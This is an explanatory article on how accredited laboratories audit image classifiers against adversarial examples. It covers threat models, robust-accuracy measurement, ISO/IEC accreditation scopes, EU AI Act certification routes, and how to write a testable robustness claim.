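# White-box adversarial testing of classifiers by accredited laboratories: what it can certify and where it falls short

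## What a white-box attack audit is

In a white-box attack audit, an independent laboratory receives a classifier's weights and code, searches for small changes to the inputs that make the classifier answer wrongly, and reports what share of its answers stay correct. The audit's vocabulary comes partly from adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on learned models, and partly from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product meets stated requirements.

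### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph of a road sign as "stop", "yield" or another sign type, or a program file as "malicious" or "harmless". Most of this research concerns neural networks, which receive an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for every class, then outputs the class with the highest score. The computation depends on the weights, often millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the model accurately classifies a large set of labelled examples. C(x) denotes the classifier's output for an input x, and y denotes the correct class. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs for which C(x) = y.

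An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a case in which researchers defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs that a driver would still recognise. Most research uses digital images, where the changes can be too slight for a person to see. Adversarial examples exist for many kinds of model and many applications. Researchers had demonstrated them against simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks.

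High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not protect a classifier from attack. Tests on such photographs, even with added blur and noise, measure how the classifier does on average when nobody is trying to fool it. An attacker can search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and needs to find only one.

### The threat model and the budget

Whether a classifier withstands attack depends on the attack, so an evaluation has to begin by stating a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes two attacker goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, C(x′) ≠ y, where C is the classifier, x′ is the altered input and y is the correct label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong answer. Every successful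 targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so untargeted attacks are harder for a classifier to withstand.

What the attacker may change needs a number. Call the change δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the threat model allows, and a norm is the rule for measuring how large a change is. Two norms are in common use:

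- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the input: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δⱼ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values in the input.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value at once, up or down, by at most 8 steps, or about 3 per cent of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. Its L2 budget for the same photographs is 0.5.

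These two budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can shift one value by half its range or shift every value by about 2 steps out of 255. The L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the second change but not the first, because it limits the shift in each value to 8 steps. A classifier's score under one norm therefore doesn't indicate its score under the other.

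Researchers keep the budgets small so that the correct class stays the same for every allowed change, but small budgets exclude much of what attackers do. Stickers on a road sign alter some pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a score at 8/255 does not measure robustness to stickers. NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

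### Levels of access

The remaining part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs to the model and see the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. An attacker with white-box access can also see the model's internals, including its architecture (the layout of the network's computations) and weights. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

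White-box access matters because it lets an auditor compute gradients directly. A gradient is a set of derivatives that gives, for every input value at once, the direction in which a small change would increase the model's error. A gradient attack searches for adversarial inputs by following these directions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each level of access allows, and gradient attacks appear only at the white-box end. Black-box attackers can estimate the same directions from repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 for recent methods, according to NIST. An auditor with white-box access can run these query-based attacks as well as gradient attacks.

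Definitions of white-box access vary. NIST includes knowledge of the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues put training data and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that earlier work had given the terms too many meanings, and instead lists individually the items a defender might reveal or keep secret. For an attack audit, it is useful to define white-box access as access to the weights, the architecture and all code that affects the output, so that the laboratory can compute gradients.

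The laboratory needs all the code because a classifier in service may have other steps wrapped around the network, such as a filter that cleans up the image or a second model that corrects it. If the laboratory receives only the network, it attacks something other than the product. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives its attacker the parameters of the classifier and of any auxiliary models, and withholds only the state of the random number generator in defences that use random numbers. White-box access can also be given without handing over a copy of the model, as in what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where auditors can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

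### True and measured robust accuracy

Take n test inputs x₁ to xₙ with correct classes y₁ to yₙ, and a budget ε in a chosen norm. A change δ is allowed if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the altered input is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change:

true robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ

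Measured robust accuracy replaces "every allowed δ" with the changes that the laboratory actually tried:

measured robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ that the attacks produced, and for δ = 0

If the classifier labels an input correctly under every allowed change, including those the attacks tried, the input counts towards both the true and the measured figures. If an input has an adversarial example that the attacks missed, it counts only towards the measured figure. The measured figure is therefore at least as high as the true one.

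Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 unaltered images right, and the attacks then find adversarial examples for 300 of the 920. Measured robust accuracy is 62 per cent. If another 150 of the 920 have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, true robust accuracy is 47 per cent, but the laboratory cannot tell this from the measured figure.

Nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a network of realistic size. There are far too many allowed changes to try them all, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method avoids a running time that explodes with size) even for networks with a single layer. Attacks give an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. One leaderboard entry from March 2021 had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23 per cent and a measured robust accuracy of 66.58 per cent under the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. The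 developers' own evaluation, which added another attack, gave 66.56 per cent. The closeness of the two results is mildly reassuring, though a different kind of attack might still have lowered the figure further.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot describe the same difficulty in terms of failures. Testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that fail, but someone who cares about security wants an upper bound. Only a proof covering all allowed changes provides one. The share of inputs with such a proof is the verified accuracy, which never exceeds true robust accuracy and is often far below it.

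### Why anyone wants an outside audit

People who buy a classifier can rarely examine its weights and would seldom know what to do with them, and regulators are in much the same position. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, developers mostly evaluated proprietary AI systems in-house and chose which methods and results to disclose. The law requires robustness without specifying a test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, but that such rules do not by themselves tell an auditor how to proceed.

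Developers' claims about their own defences have a poor record. NIST describes a history of published defences that did well against relatively weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. This can happen even when developers are honest, because a careless or badly configured attack finds few adversarial examples, as does a good attack on a robust model, and both produce the same high robustness score. A developer who hopes the defence works has little reason to keep searching for adversarial examples.

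Some developers have resisted deeper access. Casper and colleagues report that Google, when lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It looks especially weak for adversarial robustness. Measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low, and white-box access lets auditors run more attacks without ruling any out, so it can only bring the measured figure closer to the true one.

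### Testing, certification, accreditation and auditing

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and a buyer who does so may think someone has endorsed a classifier when no one has. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write the standards in this field, gives the standard definitions.

Suppose a laboratory attacks a road-sign classifier and reports a measured robust accuracy of 61 per cent at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This is testing, which means determining a characteristic of an object according to a procedure. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) stress in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* that testing does not include an attestation, a formal statement that the object meets its requirements, though it can serve as the basis for one.

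Certification is a statement of conformity from a body independent of both the developer and the users. If the requirement was at least 55 per cent under the same conditions, a certification body can review the laboratory's report and attest that the classifier conforms. When the developer makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an external consultant who acts for the developer and under its control still counts as the developer's own. A certificate does not in itself carry any contractual or legal guarantee.

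An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities. Accreditation bodies usually assess testing laboratories against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. They do not assess the road-sign classifier itself, so a classifier "tested by an accredited laboratory" may still have scored very badly.

"Audit" is the most loosely used of the four terms. ISO/IEC defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand, but writers on AI often use the word for almost any structured evaluation of a model. Owotogbe and colleagues use it more strictly. They define a robustness audit as a judgement of whether the available evidence supports a specific claim, within a defined scope and against stated criteria. Test results are one kind of evidence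 among several. A white-box attack audit centres on testing and uses the results to judge the claim, and it may or may not lead to certification.

In machine-learning papers, "certified" robustness means a mathematical guarantee, the kind that verified accuracy is based on, and does not involve a certification body.

### The course of an audit

The developer and the laboratory first agree on a claim, which names the exact version of the classifier, the threat model, the test inputs and the score needed to pass. The developer then gives the laboratory access to the weights and code. The laboratory runs an attack suite, a set of attacks whose settings it fixed before seeing the classifier, and checks whether any good score reflects real robustness or only a failure in the attacks' search. Next it studies the classifier and its defences and designs adaptive attacks, which target that model's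 weak points. It estimates how much the choice of test inputs could have changed the result by chance, then reports the score and the conditions under which it holds. If the client wants a certificate, a certification body reviews the report and decides whether to issue one. Any later change to the model, its surrounding code or the known attacks can undermine the conclusion, and someone then has to decide whether to test again.

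## How testing laboratories are accredited and who may certify

A buyer cannot easily judge the laboratory that produced a robustness score. Accreditation partly addresses this problem by having a national body check the laboratory's competence, while similar bodies from other countries check the national body.

### The chain of recognition

The highest level of the accreditation system is an agreement among accreditation bodies in different countries to accept one another's work. Until the end of 2025 there were two such agreements: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the other for certification bodies. The two organisations have merged. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026),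 their successor, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, began full operation on 1 January 2026, with a single Multilateral Recognition Arrangement covering the scopes of both earlier agreements. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, dates the decision to merge to October 2019 and counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members.

The merger changes little for someone holding an accredited report. Existing accreditations are still recognised, and the old ILAC and IAF marks stay valid until the new organisation's mark replaces them. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, written for the British accreditation body's customers, tells them to keep using the old marks until then, so an old mark on a report from 2026 is no reason to doubt it.

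Accreditation bodies qualify for the arrangement through peer evaluation. Assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies check that the applicant meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for organisations that accredit others. Regional groups, such as European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), organise much of this work. Each EU member state has one national accreditation body, which acts as a public authority and may not make a profit. Examples are DAkkS in Germany, Cofrac in France and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. The United States has several accreditation bodies, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB).

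The organisations that deal with products and their makers are below the accreditation bodies, and the standard that applies to each depends on the work it does.

| Standard | Kind of body | What it does | Possible part in an attack audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing or calibration laboratory | Determines a characteristic by following a procedure | Runs the attacks and reports measured robust accuracy |
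| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examines an item against requirements, with professional judgement where the requirements are general | Judges whether the defence and the evidence for it are adequate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certification body for products, processes and services | Reviews the evidence and attests conformity | Decides whether to issue a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certification body for management systems | Audits how an organisation runs its processes | Checks how the developer controls changes to the model, without testing the model |

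One company can hold several of these accreditations. DEKRA, a large German testing and certification group, lists Dutch accreditations under all four standards, for work as varied as fire alarms, biofuels and taxi inspections. A buyer of classifiers therefore learns almost nothing from the fact that DEKRA is accredited.

### What an assessor examines at a laboratory

A laboratory applies to its national accreditation body, which sends a team that normally includes an expert in the type of test concerned. The team reads procedures, interviews staff, watches tests in progress and traces finished reports back to the raw records. It assesses the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard that also applies to soil analysis and electrical testing. The standard does not mention adversarial examples, so someone has to work out what each requirement means for a laboratory that attacks classifiers.

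Under the impartiality requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must identify pressures that could distort its results, keep that analysis up to date and act on what it finds. A laboratory that helped to design a classifier's defence has an obvious conflict of interest. One that earns most of its income from a single developer has a less obvious conflict, which attack testing makes worse because a weak attack costs less to run and gives the client a better score. But the standard does not require a laboratory to be independent of the developer. A developer's in-house laboratory can be accredited if it manages the conflict properly, so a buyer has to check for independence separately.

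The laboratory must define the competence each role requires, show how it trains and supervises staff, and authorise named individuals for particular tasks. Under the standard, running an established method, developing a new one and interpreting the results each need authorisation. This matters because running a standard attack from a software library takes modest skill, while working out why a defence resists it may take a research background. An assessor could reasonably ask to see earlier defences that the laboratory's analysts had broken. The accreditation body needs someone who can judge the answer, and such people are probably scarce.

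Method validation means showing, with evidence, that a method suits its intended use. A laboratory that adopts a recognised standard method only has to verify that it can perform the method properly, but it must validate any method it writes itself or any standard method it uses outside the intended range. Most gradient attacks come from research papers and open-source code, so a laboratory would normally have to validate them. ISO/IEC 17025 lists several techniques for this, including checks against reference items, comparison with other validated methods and deliberate variation of the settings. For a gradient attack, the laboratory might use classifiers with known adversarial examples as reference items and confirm that the attack finds those examples. It might also double the number of search steps and see whether the score falls. A large fall would mean that the original setting was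 too low. The laboratory must also authorise, document and validate any change to its software configuration before using it.

Measurement uncertainty is harder to carry over to robustness testing. A laboratory that reports the lead content of a water sample also estimates how far the true value might lie from the reported one. A robustness score is uncertain partly because it depends on which inputs are tested. If a classifier scores 62 per cent on 1,000 randomly chosen images, the usual 95 per cent interval is about 3 percentage points either way. Some attacks also start from random points, so their results vary between runs. A laboratory can estimate both effects by standard methods. It cannot use those methods to estimate how many adversarial examples all of its attacks missed, and running the same attacks on more images does not reveal them. When uncertainty cannot be calculated rigorously,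 ISO/IEC 17025 accepts an estimate based on theory or experience, but for missed adversarial examples such an estimate would be close to a guess.

The standard also requires a laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item, or equivalent ones, to several participants and compares their results. Such a test is unusually easy to arrange for classifiers because every participant can receive an identical copy. The organiser could also include a model with a hidden weakness.

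The last item is the report, which must identify what was tested and the method used, describe any departures from the method and make clear that the results apply only to the item tested. For a classifier, that means identifying the exact weights and code, since two versions with the same product name can behave differently. If the report declares a pass or a fail, it must also state the decision rule, which sets how uncertainty is taken into account. Only people authorised by the laboratory may give opinions and interpretations in the report, and the laboratory must record the basis for them.

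### The scope of accreditation

Accreditation applies only to the activities listed in the scope of accreditation, usually an annex to the certificate. The scope typically states what the laboratory may test, which characteristic it measures and which method it follows. For work outside the scope, the laboratory has the same standing as any other competent firm. Accreditation bodies generally allow it to report such work if it marks the results as outside the scope.

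Cofrac's *Accreditation Certificate N° 1-7402* shows how narrow a scope can be. It covers CLR Labs, a biometric testing laboratory in La Ciotat, France, from 1 May 2026 to 30 April 2030. The technical annex has four entries:

- presentation attacks on fingerprint scanners
- presentation attacks on face recognition systems
- injection attacks on face recognition systems
- error rates of face recognition systems when they verify a person's identity

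In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask or a moulded fingertip. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds false data directly into the system. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that CLR Labs claims to be the first biometric laboratory in Europe to obtain ISO 17025 accreditation from a European accreditation body.

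These are real attacks on products that contain classifiers, and small norm-bounded changes do not cover them. However, they are not gradient attacks. An attacker could inject an adversarial example produced by a gradient attack, but the annex gives no method for computing one and does not mention access to a model's weights.

The annex also specifies how far the laboratory may depart from its listed methods. For recognised methods, such as the ISO/IEC standards on presentation attacks, CLR Labs may follow later revisions without a new accreditation decision. For its four internal methods, Cofrac grants a fixed scope, under which the laboratory must follow the listed procedure without technical modifications. If a laboratory had a fixed scope for a gradient attack, and an analyst rewrote the loss function to get around a defence that disrupted the gradients, the rewritten attack would probably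 fall outside the accreditation, even though it was the better test.

Accreditation bodies can grant wider, flexible scopes. Under the widest, a laboratory may develop and validate new methods within a defined field without asking permission for each one. This would suit attack testing better, but the accreditation body must then trust the laboratory's own process for approving methods, and a laboratory new to the field may not yet have earned that trust.

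A buyer should get the annex from the accreditation body rather than rely on the logo in a brochure. Cofrac warns that it can suspend, change or withdraw an accreditation at any time, and directs readers to its website for the current scope. The relevant entry would name the object (such as an image classifier), the characteristic (measured robust accuracy under a stated threat model) and the attack method.

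### What accredited bodies offer for AI

AI-specific accreditation is new and has so far concentrated on biometrics. DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the RvA had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric system under the EU's AI Act: those that identify people at a distance, those that infer emotions and those that sort people into categories by physical or behavioural traits. In the announcement, DEKRA calls itself both the first accredited "certification body" and the first accredited "laboratory" for such systems, although these are different roles under different standards. It does not name the standard or any test method there. DEKRA's web page of Dutch accreditations has no entry for the AI Act, though it links to separate scope documents that may contain one.

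The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and runs a large certification business, followed within weeks. BSI (2026) reported on 24 March that it had obtained a temporary accreditation from the RvA for the same three kinds of system. In October it opened an assessment service for them. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the service is a pilot because BSI is still working towards designation as a notified body, the status that EU law requires for formal certification. For now, the service helps clients prepare for a conformity assessment but cannot issue the required certificate. DEKRA had not announced notified-body status either.

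BSI launched two other schemes at the same time. One tests applications built on large language models for qualities such as factual consistency and toxicity. The other examines how a developer manages the risks of a particular AI product and leads to a certificate. Biometric Update mentions no adversarial attack in either scheme, so a developer could hold that certificate for a classifier that had never been tested against one.

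TÜV SÜD, another German testing and certification group, uses technology from QuantPi, a German maker of AI-testing software. QuantPi's method does not need a model's internals, so it can be used when a developer refuses to share weights, but it cannot by itself support a white-box attack audit. QuantPi describes its quality system as "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025. Any organisation can declare itself aligned with a standard, but accreditation requires a check by an outside assessor, so a buyer who sees "aligned", "compliant" or "based on" should ask for a certificate number.

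NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for AI, runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. The lab is accredited for inspection under ISO/IEC 17020, not for testing under ISO/IEC 17025. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025) classes it as a Type C, second-party body, meaning it belongs to an organisation with an interest in the items inspected but offers inspections to outsiders. One entry covers the conformity of electronic hardware with the functional safety requirements of NVIDIA's own DRIVE platform for vehicles. Functional safety covers harm from malfunctions, not harm caused by someone searching for the system's mistakes.

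ANAB (2025) has since added standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural technology to the laboratory's remit. ANAB (2026) described the laboratory as its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI systems, intended for companies that build with NVIDIA Halos. On its *safety certification* page, NVIDIA tells sensor makers that the laboratory's report and certificate give vehicle manufacturers confidence that a component meets the requirements for use with NVIDIA hardware. This is a sensible service for NVIDIA's suppliers and customers, and the accreditation discloses the relationship, but the service does not provide an independent assessment of whether a classifier withstands attack.

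No published scope for any of these bodies is known to list a gradient-based white-box attack. The evidence is strongest for CLR Labs, whose annex lists every method. It is weaker for DEKRA and BSI, which have announced the kinds of system they may assess but not how they would test them, and for NVIDIA's laboratory, whose long scope may include security methods beyond the entries described here. Anyone commissioning an audit today will probably have to use a laboratory accredited for something else or wait while a willing laboratory extends its scope.

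### The European route to a certificate

Anyone can sell a private certificate of robustness, and its worth depends on who issued it and under what rules. But only a notified body can issue a certificate under the AI Act, and accreditation is just the first step towards becoming a notified body.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the German accreditation body DAkkS in a personal capacity, describes accreditation as the preferred way for a prospective notified body to prove its competence. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard, for bodies that will use the AI Act's own third-party procedure, because that procedure covers a product's technical documentation as well as the developer's management system. The recommendation is not legally binding.

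The body submits its accreditation certificate with an application to the notifying authority in its member state. If the authority is satisfied, it designates the body and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object, or two months if the body relied on evidence other than accreditation. The body may act as a notified body only after that period. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the bodies that have completed the process.

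The notification also limits what the body may assess. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a list of codes for this purpose. A body might have codes AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine-learning systems that process images and video. The codes describe the kind of system and its underlying technology but don't refer to test methods, so a notified body with the right codes for a face recognition system may still have no experience of gradient attacks.

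The AI Act's third-party procedure is in its Annex VII. The notified body assesses the developer's quality management system and the technical documentation for the product and, under certain conditions, may examine the model itself. Far fewer classifiers have to go through this than the phrase "high-risk AI" suggests. Jacobs and colleagues show that the route depends on why the law treats a system as high-risk:

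- Biometric systems may use internal control, in which developers assess their own product, but only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules with official EU recognition. Otherwise they must use Annex VII.
- Systems in the Act's other listed areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, use internal control, with no notified body.
- AI that forms a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, follows the assessment procedure that already exists for that product.
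- Vehicles belong to a group of products for which no AI Act assessment procedure applies yet. Future changes to vehicle law are supposed to supply one.

The road-sign classifier from earlier examples would probably fall into the last group if it were a safety component in a car. Its developer could commission an attack audit and get a private certificate, but no notified body could certify it under the AI Act.

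For regulated products, the accreditation standard also changes with the product. EA recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for most of the procedures that Jacobs and colleagues examined, but in several cases it recommends the standard for management-system auditors, with added requirements for product knowledge, and in three cases the inspection standard. They describe no case in which EA recommends ISO/IEC 17025. A certification body under ISO/IEC 17065 must ensure that any testing it relies on meets the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, but the testers need not be accredited themselves. Even a notified body's certificate may therefore be based on attack tests that no accreditation body has specifically assessed, or on a review of the developer's own tests.

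Jacobs and colleagues also note that scholars have criticised the use of private assessment bodies that are under contract to the developers they assess. Accreditation and designation are meant to control that relationship, and both include rules on impartiality. The assessor still has an incentive to favour the developer, which pays it and can take its next product elsewhere.

The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems through an amending regulation, citing delays in standards and in member states' arrangements for conformity assessment. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. DEKRA's March announcement and other material from early 2026 still gave August 2026 as the deadline.

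The regulation is also meant to increase the supply of assessors. Bodies that apply under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application where the product law allows it. Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products if an authority has already checked that they meet certain of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission takes responsibility for pre-market assessment of certain systems that need third-party assessment and come under its AI Office, such as some built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group.

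### Britain, California and India

In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government considered accrediting the firms that assess AI, but gave priority to building a profession, with a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills that might later support certification of individuals. It reasoned that accreditation needs settled standards and that AI assurance has too few of them. The emphasis on people has some merit for attack audits, because the quality of an adaptive attack depends heavily on the analyst. But a qualified individual can still work for a firm with poor records or a conflict of interest, both of which an accreditation assessor would examine.

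California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, and members of the public could report misconduct. Enrolment is not a technical assessment, so an entry would not show that an auditor can carry out a gradient attack.

In India, the Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification Directorate (STQC), part of the electronics and information technology ministry, runs laboratories and certification schemes. It certifies biometric devices for Aadhaar, the national identity system. Public ownership removes the assessor's commercial dependence on the developer, but the assessor may lack impartiality for a different reason when the government is also the product's main customer.

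### Whether ISO/IEC 17025 suits attack testing

Some people doubt that ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, can work for security, because they think accreditation penalises a laboratory that departs from its written procedure to find a weakness. The standard fits most naturally where a laboratory measures the same property in one sample after another. A water laboratory can use the same method for years, check it against samples of known composition and expect another laboratory to get nearly the same answer. An attack laboratory tests products whose designers may have tried to defeat the usual methods. A new attack can make last year's test suite obsolete, and the most revealing test may be one that an analyst has just invented.

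Accredited laboratories can change their testing tools, though with some delay. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to replace old methods with new ones after validation. It also allows a departure from a method if the laboratory documents, justifies and authorises the change and the customer agrees. Much of the rigidity comes from having a fixed scope of accreditation, and accreditation bodies also offer flexible scopes. Even so, a careful laboratory may need weeks to validate a new attack that anyone can download the day its inventors publish the code, and longer if the accreditation body has to extend the scope.

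Accredited testing already relies on expert judgement in other fields. Forensic laboratories hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for comparing fingerprints, where the result depends on an examiner's opinion. The closest precedent for adversarial testing of classifiers is Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its laboratories commonly work under ISO/IEC 17025, and their evaluations include attempts to break into the product. ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, a technical specification from 2021, adapts the laboratory standard to that work. CLR Labs' accreditation is a smaller example, since trying to fool a fingerprint scanner also takes some skill and ingenuity.

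Another reply is to divide the work. A laboratory could run a fixed attack suite as an accredited test, and an inspection body could judge the defence under ISO/IEC 17020, which explicitly allows for professional judgement. The same organisation might do both. Readers could then see which findings another laboratory should be able to reproduce and which depend on the skill of particular people.

These replies work well for the fixed suite. Two competent laboratories that run the same attacks with the same settings on the same classifier should report nearly the same score, and accreditation gives good reason to believe that each did what its report describes. For adaptive attacks, the objection still largely holds. One accredited laboratory might report a score of 62 per cent while another, with a better idea for an attack, reduces the same classifier's score to 47 per cent. Both could have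 qualified staff, complete records and valid methods. An assessor can check that the first laboratory made a serious attempt, but not that it found the strongest possible attack.

A practical approach is for the buyer to ask for both accredited tests and adaptive attacks, and to have the report mark which results fall within the accredited scope. Dropping the adaptive attacks so that every page could carry the accreditation mark would be a mistake, because the report would look more authoritative but contain weaker evidence.

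## Writing the claim: model, attacker and access

A laboratory can test a claim only if the parties agree beforehand what result would refute it. Owotogbe and colleagues say that a robustness claim must identify the system or component being assessed, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions it must withstand and the criterion for acceptance. They advise auditors to settle these points before choosing tests. An auditor who starts from a convenient tool may measure something the buyer didn't ask about.

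Their example is an image classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy on images with random noise of a stated severity. A claim about attacks needs more detail because an attacker, unlike noise, studies the classifier and keeps trying to fool it.

### From a slogan to a testable claim

Suppose a developer advertises RoadSign 4.2, an invented road-sign classifier, as "robust to adversarial inputs". No test could refute this claim, because even if a laboratory produced a thousand adversarial examples, the developer could answer that the changes were unrealistic, the photographs were unusual or the laboratory had used an old version. A testable claim rules out these answers by specifying in advance which changes, photographs and version it covers.

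The claim first specifies the exact version of the product and where the product begins and ends. RoadSign 4.2 receives an image of 64 × 64 pixels, smooths it with a filter, runs the network and withholds its answer if the highest score is below a threshold. The claim covers all of these steps because they are all part of what the customer buys.

The claim also defines a population of images and a way of sampling from it, because a classifier that withstands attacks on sharp daylight photographs may fail on blurred ones taken at dusk. The laboratory should draw the sample itself, from images that the developer has not used in training, and check that the labels are right.

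The claim must specify a norm and a budget for the allowed changes, here L-infinity and 8/255, and where in the product the attacker makes them. For RoadSign, the attacker alters the image before the smoothing filter, because nobody outside the product can reach the filtered image.

The attacker wants any wrong answer and knows the weights and all the code. The budget determines which changes are possible, and knowledge only makes the harmful ones easier to find. If no allowed change fools the classifier, no attacker within that budget can fool it, however much they know. The developer may object that real attackers will not have the weights, but the result applies to those attackers too, and it still holds if an employee leaks the weights.

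Effort is harder to specify. The claim can't cover every allowed change, because that would require computing true robust accuracy, which nobody can do for a realistic network. It therefore states how hard the laboratory must try, for example by naming a version of its attack suite and a minimum number of days for adaptive attacks. Real attackers can take as long as they like, so passing a test that requires little effort gives little assurance against them.

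The claim must also say what its score is a percentage of. If a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 unaltered images right and 620 of those answers survive the attacks, the score is 62 per cent of all images but 67 per cent of the images it first got right. The claim must also say how to count a withheld answer. The RoadSign claim counts it as wrong, because a car that fails to read a stop sign is in danger whatever the reason. A website that sends doubtful photographs to a human moderator could reasonably count it as a success. Some errors also matter more than others. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A claim for such a filter might count only attacks that make harmful videos look harmless.

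The last elements are the pass mark and the decision rule, which has to allow for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. The finished claim might read:

> RoadSign 4.2 has a measured robust accuracy of at least 55 per cent. This claim applies to the version with the file hashes listed in the annex, including its smoothing filter and answer threshold. The laboratory measures accuracy on 2,000 images drawn at random from photographs of road signs taken by vehicle cameras in Germany in daylight between March and August 2026. The attacker may change each colour value of the image that RoadSign receives by at most 8/255, seeks any wrong answer, and knows the weights and all code. A withheld answer counts as wrong, and the score is a share of all 2,000 images. The laboratory runs version 3 of its attack suite and then spends at least 15 working days on adaptive attacks. RoadSign passes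 if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is at least 55 per cent. The claim does not cover stickers, rotated images or night-time photographs.

The final sentence is easy to omit, and a developer may prefer to leave it out. Owotogbe and colleagues want a claim's exclusions to be stated and justified.

### How the norm and the budget decide the result

A simplified classifier with only two classes shows how much depends on the norm. Let g be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, so that the classifier answers correctly while g is above 0. Suppose that changing input value j by δⱼ changes g by wⱼδⱼ, where wⱼ is a fixed number. The largest fall in g that an attacker can cause is then:

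- with an L-infinity budget ε: ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)
- with an L2 budget ε: ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

With the L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. With the L2 budget, the attacker concentrates the change on the values that affect g most.

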